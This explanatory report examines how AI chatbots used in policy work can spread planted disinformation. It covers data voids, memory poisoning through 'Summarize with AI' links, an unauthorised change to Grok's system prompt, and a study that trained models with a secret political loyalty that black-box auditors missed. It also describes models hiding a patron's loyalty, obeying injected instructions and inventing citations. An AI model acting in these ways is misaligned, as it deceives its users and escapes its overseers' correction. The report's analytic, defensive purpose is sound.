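Comparisons within a single audit are better evidence for this effect because the method stays the same. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), another NewsGuard audit, tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods, five about Taiwan and five about the West. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods about Taiwan 35% of the time and those about the West 20% of the time. Lin and Blachez think the likely reason is that foreign media report little local news from Taiwan, so Chinese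 state media dominate the available sources. With so few falsehoods in each group, though, one or two unusual ones could account for part of the difference.

Samples differ in which chatbots they cover as well as in size. Nearly all the Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues found came from Microsoft's Copilot. Roughly three in ten of its answers contained one, while the other chatbots' answers almost never did. An average across chatbots is therefore of little use to a ministry that uses only one. Answers from the same chatbot can also vary. GDI asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times, and the answers ranged from a statement that there was no evidence of a Russian takeover to a flat assertion that it had happened.

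Greene and Shapiro have by far the largest sample and the best estimate of what happens when someone asks a chatbot about the war in Ukraine. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), their own summary of the study, argues that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small, but size is only part of the explanation. A small sample makes a rate uncertain in either direction, and the small study by Alyukov and colleagues found a low rate. GDI's rate is high mostly because it deliberately chose voids and used a broad definition, and more questions of the same kind would probably not have brought the rate below 10%.

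### The rate for an obscure topic

An analyst can rely on Greene and Shapiro's result for questions about the general course of the war, but the tests of data voids are a better guide for work on a single village or a duty on ceramic tiles. Even GDI's strict rates of 20% and 34% may be too low, because they leave out answers that attributed a claim to its source without questioning it. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%. If every repetition without a warning or rebuttal counts as a failure, the failure rate is about 28% of all answers for Claude and 57% for Mistral.

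Readers can also miss a warning that comes late in a chatbot's answer. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment by the American broadcaster with NewsGuard, describes an answer from Meta AI about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally. The answer attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph. An official who copied the opening into a briefing would have left out the caveat.

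All these rates apply only where someone has already published a false claim. Most obscure topics probably attract no propagandist, and nobody has measured how many do. If one in 20 had planted material, and a model presented it as true a third of the time, the risk for a question on a randomly chosen obscure topic would be:

0.05 × 0.33 ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%

But the average would mislead the tile official, because a subject that an interest group stands to profit from is not typical.

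Search engines, the usual alternative to chatbots, may do no better. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them. They left a falsehood wholly unchallenged less often than search engines did. NPR counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a fair objection to treating the failure rate as an average, but the rate still matters to people whose work consists of rare questions.

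Most sources that chatbots cite are respectable. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) examined roughly 28,700 sources that four assistants cited across several topics and found about 130 disinformation sources on Russia and Ukraine, about three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as Pravda. Citations of disinformation cluster where better sources are missing.

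Alyukov and colleagues conclude from the same pattern that data voids explain the Pravda links better than deliberate "grooming" of language models. Their findings count against the idea that Pravda has changed what models have learned about the war in general, since that should have affected broad questions too. They are much weaker evidence against retrieval poisoning, because a network that publishes 10,000 items a day on details no newspaper covers would produce this pattern whether its operators meant to exploit voids or just published everything they could. The researchers also acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially.

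### A fake video and a sham think tank

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an online video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before the social network X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers, including the analysis company Graphika, linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos.

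By the next morning, AI products were repeating the false accusation. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot did so when NewsGuard asked about it, as did Google's AI Overview, which cited pages that didn't mention it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by the former US intelligence official Jessica Brandt, attributes this to a gap in breaking-news coverage, since nobody had yet published an authoritative rebuttal.

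In this case, planted material changed chatbots' answers within a day, too fast for training to be the cause. Brandt doubts that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots, and the group may simply have benefited from them. The video was deliberate disinformation either way, but it was poisoning only if its makers meant AI models to pick it up. There is also no evidence that a chatbot's answer changed anyone's vote. A void of this kind tends to close once reporters and fact-checkers publish on the subject, whereas the void around a small country's tile exports could last for years.

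Two months earlier OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the accounts' promotion of the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel and a website registered in February 2025. The site claimed that its experts included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong names, such as an article on migration policy attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

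The institute also published a country-by-country "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favourably, and hostile reports on France, Germany and the European Union. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts advertising the site. Most of these posts reached few people, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

OpenAI does not report that any chatbot retrieved the institute's pages or that any analyst used its index. The operators had planted the material, which is only the first step towards influencing a decision. The site still shows what a more sophisticated planted source could look like. Someone preparing a country comparison might ask an assistant for this sort of index. The copied articles would also pass a check on writing quality, because they are real scholarship. Only the authors and the institution are false,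 and a model that receives a passage of text may have little information with which to check either.

### Companies, states and assistants' memory

Companies also want chatbots to repeat their claims, and a field called generative engine optimisation has developed to help them. Guerra and colleagues cite an early study in which a change to the text of low-ranked pages increased their presence in AI answers by up to 115%. Much of this work is ordinary marketing, and a clear, accurate product page harms nobody. But the tile producers could use the same methods to promote their fabricated study.

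Governments finance some of the content that chatbots cite. Lin and Blachez found that Copilot cited a site called AmigoNews for the false claim that eight million Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. VIGINUM had found that employees of Chinese state media run AmigoNews and 12 similar fake news sites. It is unclear whether they write for chatbots, people or both.

Some businesses have gone further and tried to alter an assistant's memory. Many assistants now keep notes about the user between conversations, such as a preference for short answers or the details of a current project. Memory poisoning adds a false fact or an unauthorised instruction to these notes. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were doing this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opened the visitor's assistant with a request to summarise the page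 and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct examples in links sent by email. They came from 31 legitimate businesses in fields that included finance, health and law.

A planted web page can affect anyone who asks about its subject, but only if a search returns it. A planted note affects one user, or perhaps everyone who shares an account, but it can influence every later answer in which the assistant uses it. By then the user may have forgotten the click that planted the note, and the answer may not list it as a source.

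Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked or whether any assistant's advice changed as a result. Its example of a finance chief who signs a bad contract on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The effect also varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft says it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot after adding protections. Still, this is among the clearest evidence of deliberate poisoning outside a laboratory, because the instructions' only purpose is to alter a model's later answers. It also suggests that vendors are the most likely to poison a procurement decision.

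### What blocking a domain can fix

Blocking the fake trade journals would keep them out of the assistant's searches, but their claims could still reach it through other pages that repeat them or quote the same official statement. GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. Without the list, 30 of 34 matched answers drew search results from those sites, and with it only one did. But the answers agreed with the false claims about as often either way, in 10 cases under one condition and 13 under the other. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect from the blocklist.

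A blocklist also goes out of date. The Pravda network has grown by adding websites, and each new one is missing from the list until somebody identifies it. Mistral told NewsGuard that its chatbot relies on vetted websites and blacklists untrustworthy ones, but the chatbot still repeated 38% of the pro-China falsehoods in the July 2026 audit. A legal ban does not by itself stop chatbots from citing a source either. In the same month, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that researchers had found chatbots citing a source under European sanctions.

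Blocking a domain also does not change the model's weights or an assistant's stored notes. Users can delete suspicious notes themselves, if they know to look for them.

The opposite approach is to allow a model to use only named sources. Einarsson and colleagues tested it on Evrópuvefur, a government-funded service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union, before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks. Five experts reviewed the answers. When the model searched the open web, they flagged at least one source in 65 of 187 answers (35%), nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. How well an answer read did not predict whether its sources were sound. Most of the flagged sources had ordinary quality problems, and the study does not report any tampering.

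The service already instructed the model to prefer reputable sites. In a separate test, adding a list of trusted domains to the instructions raised those domains' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. The model may not follow such a list, so to enforce it, an organisation has to make the search software discard results from all other domains.

Restricting the model to the service's own archive made its sources more trustworthy but reduced coverage. The experts flagged these articles far less often, and only for being out of date, since the archive dated from 2011 to 2013. When the archive held nothing relevant, the model's output stated this. That answer is frustrating for a minister with two weeks to decide, but it is safer than a fabricated loss estimate.

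Someone also has to choose what goes on any such list. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of letting a public body decide which sources chatbots may use to answer citizens. A complete block would also hide what Russian state media are saying, which a foreign ministry often needs to know.

Filling the void avoids some of these problems. Alyukov and colleagues recommend more support for reliable reporting on neglected subjects, and warnings on searches that return few high-quality results. In the tile dispute, the exporting country's ministry already has customs records that contradict the fake study. If it publishes them on an open page, using the words people use to ask about the duty, chatbots will at least have something other than the planted study to retrieve.

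## Tampering by owners, insiders and suppliers

Blocking fake trade journals and publishing better customs data protect a ministry against outsiders, but not against people who already control the assistant, such as the company that owns the model, an employee who can edit its settings, or a supplier who passes on an altered copy. These people can change the assistant directly instead of planting a page and hoping that a search returns it.

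### What direct access allows

The quickest way to tamper with an assistant is to edit its standing instructions, known as the system prompt. One added sentence can affect the next answer, and deleting it restores the old behaviour. Users do not normally see these instructions.

An insider with access to the fine-tuning data can change the model by adding examples directly, without having to get pages past the developer's filters as an outsider would. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model a simple backdoor using fewer than 900 examples.

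Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can retrain them, sometimes cheaply, and pass on the result. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a congressional report's estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of a leading Chinese open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Removing refusals is not political tampering, but the estimate gives an idea of what retraining costs.

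A company that hosts a model on its own servers can replace it overnight for every customer. An organisation that runs a downloaded copy is safe from this until it installs a new version.

| Route | Whose answers change | What it takes | Where the traces are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Everyone who uses that assistant, at once | Permission to edit a text file | The company's edit history |
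| Fine-tuning data | Everyone who uses the model or a model built on it | Access to the training set | The stored examples, if the developer keeps them |
| Weights | Whoever runs the altered copy | A copy of the weights and some computing power | Differences from a trusted original, if one exists |
| Updates | Every customer of a hosted service | Control over releases | The supplier's version records |
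| Poisoning from outside | Anyone whose model learns from or retrieves the material | Websites, or access to other people's | Often public pages |

Investigators can often use a search engine to find pages that an outsider planted. Evidence of inside tampering is mostly in the company's own records, which the company may not want to share because they are embarrassing or because it ordered the change itself.

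### An unauthorised change to Grok

The clearest public case of tampering through instructions occurred at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt that its chatbot Grok uses when replying to posts on X. According to xAI's statement, which IT-Online reproduced, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies.

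For several hours, Grok made false statements about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed because the statements appeared in answers to unrelated questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI investigated and said that whoever made the change had got round its review process for prompts. It began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and added checks to stop employees from editing them without review. It also promised a team that would watch around the clock for problems its automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

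Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* points out that xAI did not name the person responsible. The company also did not disclose the altered wording. Grok produced a supposed quotation from its instructions when users asked, but a language model can invent such a quotation. By xAI's account, the tampering was deliberate and reached the public, but who did it and why remain unknown, and there is no sign that it changed anyone's decision.

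Three months earlier, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that time too, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The February change is more worrying for anyone who uses a chatbot to prepare policy advice, because an answer that leaves out a few sources looks normal, unlike one that brings up South Africa in a conversation about baseball.

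People found the May change within hours because it was so clumsy. If it had applied only to questions about South African land reform and had merely put one side's arguments first, few users would have had reason to complain. The cases that become public are therefore mostly careless ones, and we can't use them to estimate how many careful ones there are, if any.

Monitoring by the company may not help much with a narrow change. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a day, 40 of them about the tile duty, and a hidden instruction alters only those 40. If a monitoring team reads 1,000 answers a day at random, the number of altered answers it can expect to see is:

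1,000 × 40 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.04 a day, or one every 25 days

The reader would then have to know enough about ceramics exports to spot the problem. Publishing the prompt is a better safeguard against this kind of change, but only if the service actually uses the published text, which outsiders cannot easily confirm. Publishing the prompt does not protect against changes to the weights.

### Secret loyalties

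In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry about a much more ambitious change, which is giving AI systems secret loyalties so that they appear to serve everyone but covertly advance the interests of one person or small group.

They argue that someone who wants to seize power illegally needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. If AI systems become able to do this work, a leader could need far fewer people. Governments and armies might themselves deploy a system that is secretly loyal to one leader, because it would not alarm everybody else as an openly loyal one would.

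Heads of AI companies are the obvious suspects, because they have access to the most capable systems before anyone else. The summary *AI-enabled coups* warns that a chief executive could use AI for research and hacking "to instil secret loyalties that others cannot detect". A loyal model that helps to build its successor might pass the loyalty on. The loyalty would not have to be in every system, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

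A coup is the extreme case, but a model with the same kind of loyalty could also bias ordinary advice, for example by making one company's bid look slightly better whenever a ministry compares suppliers. Unlike Grok's altered prompt, this loyalty would leave no instruction to find, and it would be more flexible than a backdoor with a fixed trigger.

Davidson and colleagues had no example of such a model, but Lamerton and Roger built a limited one in 2026. They trained three sizes of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to favour a particular politician in rare circumstances. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit that politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

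In new test conversations that met the conditions, each of the three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. When the conversation concerned a different politician, they showed it at most once in 100 conversations. Auditors who did not know which politician to look for generally missed the loyalty.

The researchers used 60,237 artificial conversations to train this loyalty, about 67 times the number of examples that the simple backdoor needed. Many of the conversations taught the model when not to act. Without those, the loyalty spread to other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly to politicians who resembled the intended one. A precise loyalty therefore seems harder to install than a general political preference, although 60,000 artificial conversations are not expensive for a company that trains models.

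The result is limited evidence for what Davidson and colleagues fear most, a model that plans on a patron's behalf in situations nobody had foreseen. This model had learned only to respond in one kind of conversation. The loyalty appeared less reliably in freer conversations, even though they were designed to bring it out. Models trained on poisoned examples mixed into a large amount of ordinary conversation showed almost no loyalty in those freer conversations, but they still showed it in 56–65% of the standard tests.

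A developer who poisons a model also risks being noticed by other staff, and whoever produces the data and runs the training has to keep quiet. Davidson and colleagues argue that fewer people will be in a position to notice as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. When Lamerton and Roger had another model read samples of the training data, it flagged poisoned conversations even where they made up only 3% of the total. Lamerton and Roger add that more sophisticated poison might get past such checks.

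The experiment shows that a narrow secret loyalty is possible, but nobody has shown that a deployed model has one. The result also means that good behavior in ordinary use does not prove a model is free of such loyalties.

### Slant in Chinese models

Most governments do not build their own models, so they have to decide which suppliers to trust. They disagree most about Chinese models, partly because the political slant of these models is public knowledge. China has said publicly that it regulates AI outputs to uphold "core socialist values", according to Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025).

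By July 2025, the US State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models standard lists of questions in Chinese and English and scoring how closely the answers followed the Communist Party's line. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias, memo shows* reported this from a memo seen by Reuters.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published tests of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The rates were fairly low, however. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for one DeepSeek model, against 2–3% for the American ones. The test used 190 questions, according to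 iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*, and they were about Chinese history and politics, where the slant should be strongest.

Language made a bigger difference in CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These figures can't be compared directly with the published DeepSeek rates, because CAISI had expanded its set of questions. But the gap between the two languages means that a ministry that tests a model only in English could miss most of the slant its Chinese-speaking analysts will encounter.

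Refusals are more common than propaganda. In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, researchers asked nine models 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models declined to answer 30–60% of the time, compared with 0–3% for the Western ones, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Users can at least see a refusal, but the study also found that the answers Chinese models did give tended to be shorter, and sometimes omitted important information or made it up.

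The slant varies among Chinese models. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI, and found that some Chinese models readily criticised the government. One of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and described the evidence. Further development can also remove the slant. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model derived from it that acknowledged the camps.

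These tests measure what a model writes, so they cannot distinguish deliberate censorship from slant inherited from state media in the training data. They are also of limited use to the tile official, because a duty between two small countries is not a sensitive subject in Beijing unless Chinese tile-makers compete for the same market.

Two findings suggest that the problem could extend beyond questions about China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek's R1 model distorted facts about the Baltic states. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Just Security cites both findings to argue for testing and restricting Chinese models. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025),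 from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, suggests that the flaws may be deliberate.

The code result doesn't provide enough support for the word "intentionally". A saboteur would want flaws in code for banks or armies, not only in code for requests that happen to mention a persecuted minority. Training a model to react badly to certain names could plausibly make its work worse whenever those names appear, without anyone having planned it. The code would be just as unsafe, but it would not be the result of tampering.

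CAISI's more recent *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives buyers less help with political slant, because it covers the model's general abilities, hacking skills and safeguards but not its politics. It does cover another weakness that matters for poisoning, which is obeying malicious instructions that an outsider has hidden in the model's material. In 2025 agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey such instructions. GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly known attacks of this kind that CAISI tried. A supplier's carelessness can thus expose a customer to tampering by others, and this risk also varies from one Chinese model to another.

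### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report by their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The report followed a seven-month examination of why American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models. The case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

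The chairmen compare these models to Huawei equipment, which spread through American phone networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove it. They argue that a company that adopts a model also takes on the influence and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that those people increasingly answer to Beijing. They also argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because anyone can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

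Bot Mutiny gives strong evidence that it is hard to trace where a model is being used. It reports that Anysphere built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI, and that the public learned of this only after an independent developer worked it out. DoorDash had authorised 25 families of Chinese models, and Airbnb was using versions of Qwen in an assistant that handled about 80,000 customer interactions a day. If somebody discovered a backdoor in one of these models, many organisations would not know whether they were running it.

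The evidence of tampering is much weaker. The chairmen's fifth finding is that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The loyalty experiment supports this, but it is also true of American models. None of the report's five headline findings is that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor in a model that American companies use. The report also has a classified annex, which the public cannot assess.

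In a separate advisory, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models on a huge scale. The accusation concerns how the developers obtained their models' abilities, not whether they corrupted the outputs.

Defenders of open-weight models can point to the control customers have. Airbnb runs its customised models on infrastructure in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Once a company has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot alter that copy. Any backdoor must already be there, and the company can take as long as it likes to look for it. It can also retrain the model to remove a slant it dislikes. The supplier of a hosted model, American or Chinese, can change it at any time.

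That advantage weakens as customers come to depend on updates. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives Beijing leverage and spreads its ideology "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses.

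The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to require a record of which models each product contains. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies agrees with their diagnosis, telling Smalley (2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that companies will always put lower costs ahead of security. The US administration has been divided. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked several earlier attempts at restrictions, but some have since left and the idea of a ban has regained support.

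The two recommendations rest on different amounts of evidence. The Cursor case is enough to justify keeping a record of which models a product contains, and that record would be useful whoever turns out to be tampering. A ban for sensitive work depends on a judgement about a government's power over its companies. It can be reasonable without proof of a backdoor, but it does not prove that one exists.

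### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The same question arose over an American supplier, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) described that designation as "typically reserved for foreign adversaries". At the time, the Pentagon was not threatening Chinese developers with similar restrictions.

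On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

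The government's argument reflects a sensible concern. An army that relies on a model in the middle of an operation has to know that the supplier won't change how the model behaves, and Anthropic had made clear that it objected to some military uses. A buyer can choose another supplier without waiting for sabotage.

But every developer can influence its model, at least until it hands over the weights, so that ability alone cannot explain why one American company is a greater risk than its competitors. Anthropic also openly stated the limits it sought, which is the opposite of covertly altering a model's answers. An open refusal can still disrupt a customer's plans, but the customer knows about it and can go elsewhere.

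In the disputes over Chinese models and over Anthropic, officials have shown that a supplier could tamper with a model and have suggested why it might want to, but they have not shown that it did. Evidence of tampering would be an altered instruction, a set of poisoned training examples, or a version of the model whose answers changed without explanation. In the Grok case, the company has at least admitted that someone altered an instruction.

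### Governments that specify a model's politics

A customer can also influence a model, particularly a customer as large as the US government. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay for the removal of its model.

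The order could reduce slant. The training sets that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned left, so a developer who does nothing to correct for this may well sell a left-leaning model. A large customer that asks about political balance gives developers a reason to measure it. The order also lets suppliers show compliance by disclosing their system prompts, specifications and test results. An agency that had received Grok's instructions in February 2025 could have seen that they excluded sources critical of the president.

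It could also introduce slant, because somebody has to decide what counts as neutral. The order singles out one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and its list of objectionable concepts includes unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose an agency asks a model whether a loan programme treats Black applicants unfairly. A supplier anxious to keep its contract might have trained the model to avoid those concepts, and the answer could then leave out relevant research. No official would have to request this. The supplier would only have to expect complaints about one kind of answer and not about the opposite kind.

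If the supplier sells the same model to everyone, the change would also reach companies and foreign governments that never agreed to the order. China's rules show how far political requirements can shape a model, although they cover services offered to the public and not just government purchases. The American example is hypothetical, since the order's text contains no information about how any supplier has responded.

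The order's effect depends on which part agencies enforce. Requiring disclosure means officials of either party can check for hidden instructions. But if agencies penalise particular conclusions, suppliers will learn to avoid them, and a later administration could use the same contracts to discourage different ones.

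## Slanted advice in policy analysis

Whatever its origin, a slant in a model affects public policy only if officials use the model for policy work. Several US agencies already do, and at least one has planned to let a model draft its regulations.

### Drafting rules with Gemini

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals. One employee recalled that at a demonstration the month before, the presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said "We want good enough", according to meeting notes. He wanted complete drafts ready for White House review within 30 days, and said that it shouldn't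 take more than 20 minutes to get a draft out of Gemini.

The plan may be less advanced than it sounds. One employee recalled that the document Gemini produced at the demonstration seemed to lack the text of the regulation, and two administration officials doubted the department's claim to be ahead of other agencies. But another employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to check the drafts.

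The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has since written a general AI policy, dated 26 August 2026, although its effective date still reads "July XX". A "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate any AI results used in a final action document, which presumably includes a published rule. The policy provides for human oversight of earlier background papers and lists of options only in general terms. Under the policy, the department deletes prompts and outputs after seven days, except those that staff must move into its official records. A rule can take months or years to write, so a reviewer who wants to know how a colleague worded a question may find that the prompt has been deleted.

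Other agencies use AI for different parts of rulemaking. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyses public comments with a generative AI tool, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank, says the US housing department and the consumer finance bureau have used a tool called SweetREX in decisions about regulations. The British trade department's well-documented Copilot trial tested an office assistant, not a tool for writing rules. None of these accounts involves tampering.

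### From the evidence to the final text

Officials usually start by collecting evidence. A slanted model could list some studies and omit others, and its list could include the fabricated study in the tile dispute. Skerry (2026), in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, warns that a model could bring in "information created for the purpose of skewing a rulemaking". Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, but Skerry sensibly points out that someone has to check every item on the list and look for what is missing.

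Checking for gaps is much harder. Ascher (2026) writes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that a lawyer can check a model's conclusion that a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check that it fits every relevant decision. Similarly, a specialist in trade law might notice that a list omits an important study, while a generalist with two weeks to write a briefing probably would not.

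Consultations raise a similar problem on a larger scale. Before a US agency issues a regulation, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, which may number in the thousands, and respond to the significant ones. A model's slanted summary of the comments could weaken or omit one side's arguments. Ascher points out that an agency may be unable to check a summary without rereading all the comments, which would defeat the purpose of having one. He suggests testing the model on past consultations that staff have already summarised, or comparing its summary with a sample of comments.

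Sampling works well for popular arguments and badly for rare ones. Suppose that 5,000 people comment, and that the summary leaves out an argument made by 40 of them. If staff read 200 comments at random, the chance that they come across the argument is:

1 − (1 − 40 ÷ 5,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80, or 80%

If only one person made the argument, the chance falls to 200 ÷ 5,000, or 4%. That person may be an engineer who has found a dangerous mistake in the proposal. This is why Ascher's version of the check, in which staff would choose comments they consider significant, is better than a random sample.

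The people who commented are the best outside check. An engineer who finds no reply to her serious objection can complain or go to court. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, cites a federal appeals court's warning that an agency may breach its duty to consider comments if it depends on "severely skewed staff summaries". The warning concerned summaries written by people, but the same reasoning probably applies to those written by a model.

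People are less likely to complain if they don't know that the agency used a model. Another Notice & Comment post suggests that the public might not notice even heavy use of AI, and that the process could seem more responsive than usual because a model can write detailed individual replies. According to Skerry, a student advocacy group sued the US Education Department in October 2025 to find out how much it had used AI in rulemaking.

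Once officials have the evidence, they set out options. A slant at this stage could change the decision without a single false statement. A briefing for the trade minister might offer a choice between a "costly and uncertain" legal challenge and a quota that "preserves good relations", but not mention that the ministry could start a challenge and negotiate a larger quota at the same time. The person most likely to notice the omission is a colleague who wanted to do both.

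Estimates of a policy's effects depend on assumptions, and a slant could change one of those. Suppose the exporters sell tiles worth €100 million a year to the country that imposed the duty, and the 20% duty raises the price to buyers by the full 20%. The loss depends on how sharply buyers react. If sales fall by half a percent for each 1% rise in price, they fall by:

20% × 0.5 = 10%, or about €10 million

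If sales fall by 2% for each 1% rise:

20% × 2 = 40%, or about €40 million

Either assumption could be defensible for some product. An economist could question the choice and redo the sum in a minute, as long as the briefing states the assumption. If the briefing gives only the result, the economist first has to notice that it depends on an assumption.

In the last stage, writing the text, a slant could produce a wider exemption, a weaker verb or a definition that leaves out one company's product. Government lawyers, White House reviewers, the affected industries and sometimes judges read the final text, which gets more readers than anything that came before it. They are likely to catch a strange exemption, but much less likely to discover that a model left out a study eight months earlier, when one official was reading up on the subject. Ascher considers the risk that nobody checks an output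 especially high for this kind of internal work.

Officials also cannot easily look for the slant in the model itself, so they can judge only what it produces. Another Notice & Comment post argues that the rules under which US agencies buy commercial products are badly suited to obtaining a model's weights, training data or audit logs.

### Studies that did not exist

Errors can pass review even when a check would take a few minutes. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued new funding notices for its programme to prevent teenage pregnancy. The notices required every grantee to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works, and supported the idea with seven citations.

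Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a lawyer for organisations that had sued the department looked up the studies and found that two did not exist. Another three had real authors but had never appeared in the journals the notices named. The lawyer found similar articles by the same authors elsewhere, but they did not support the department's claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, while the notices cited it for a point about adolescents' decisions.

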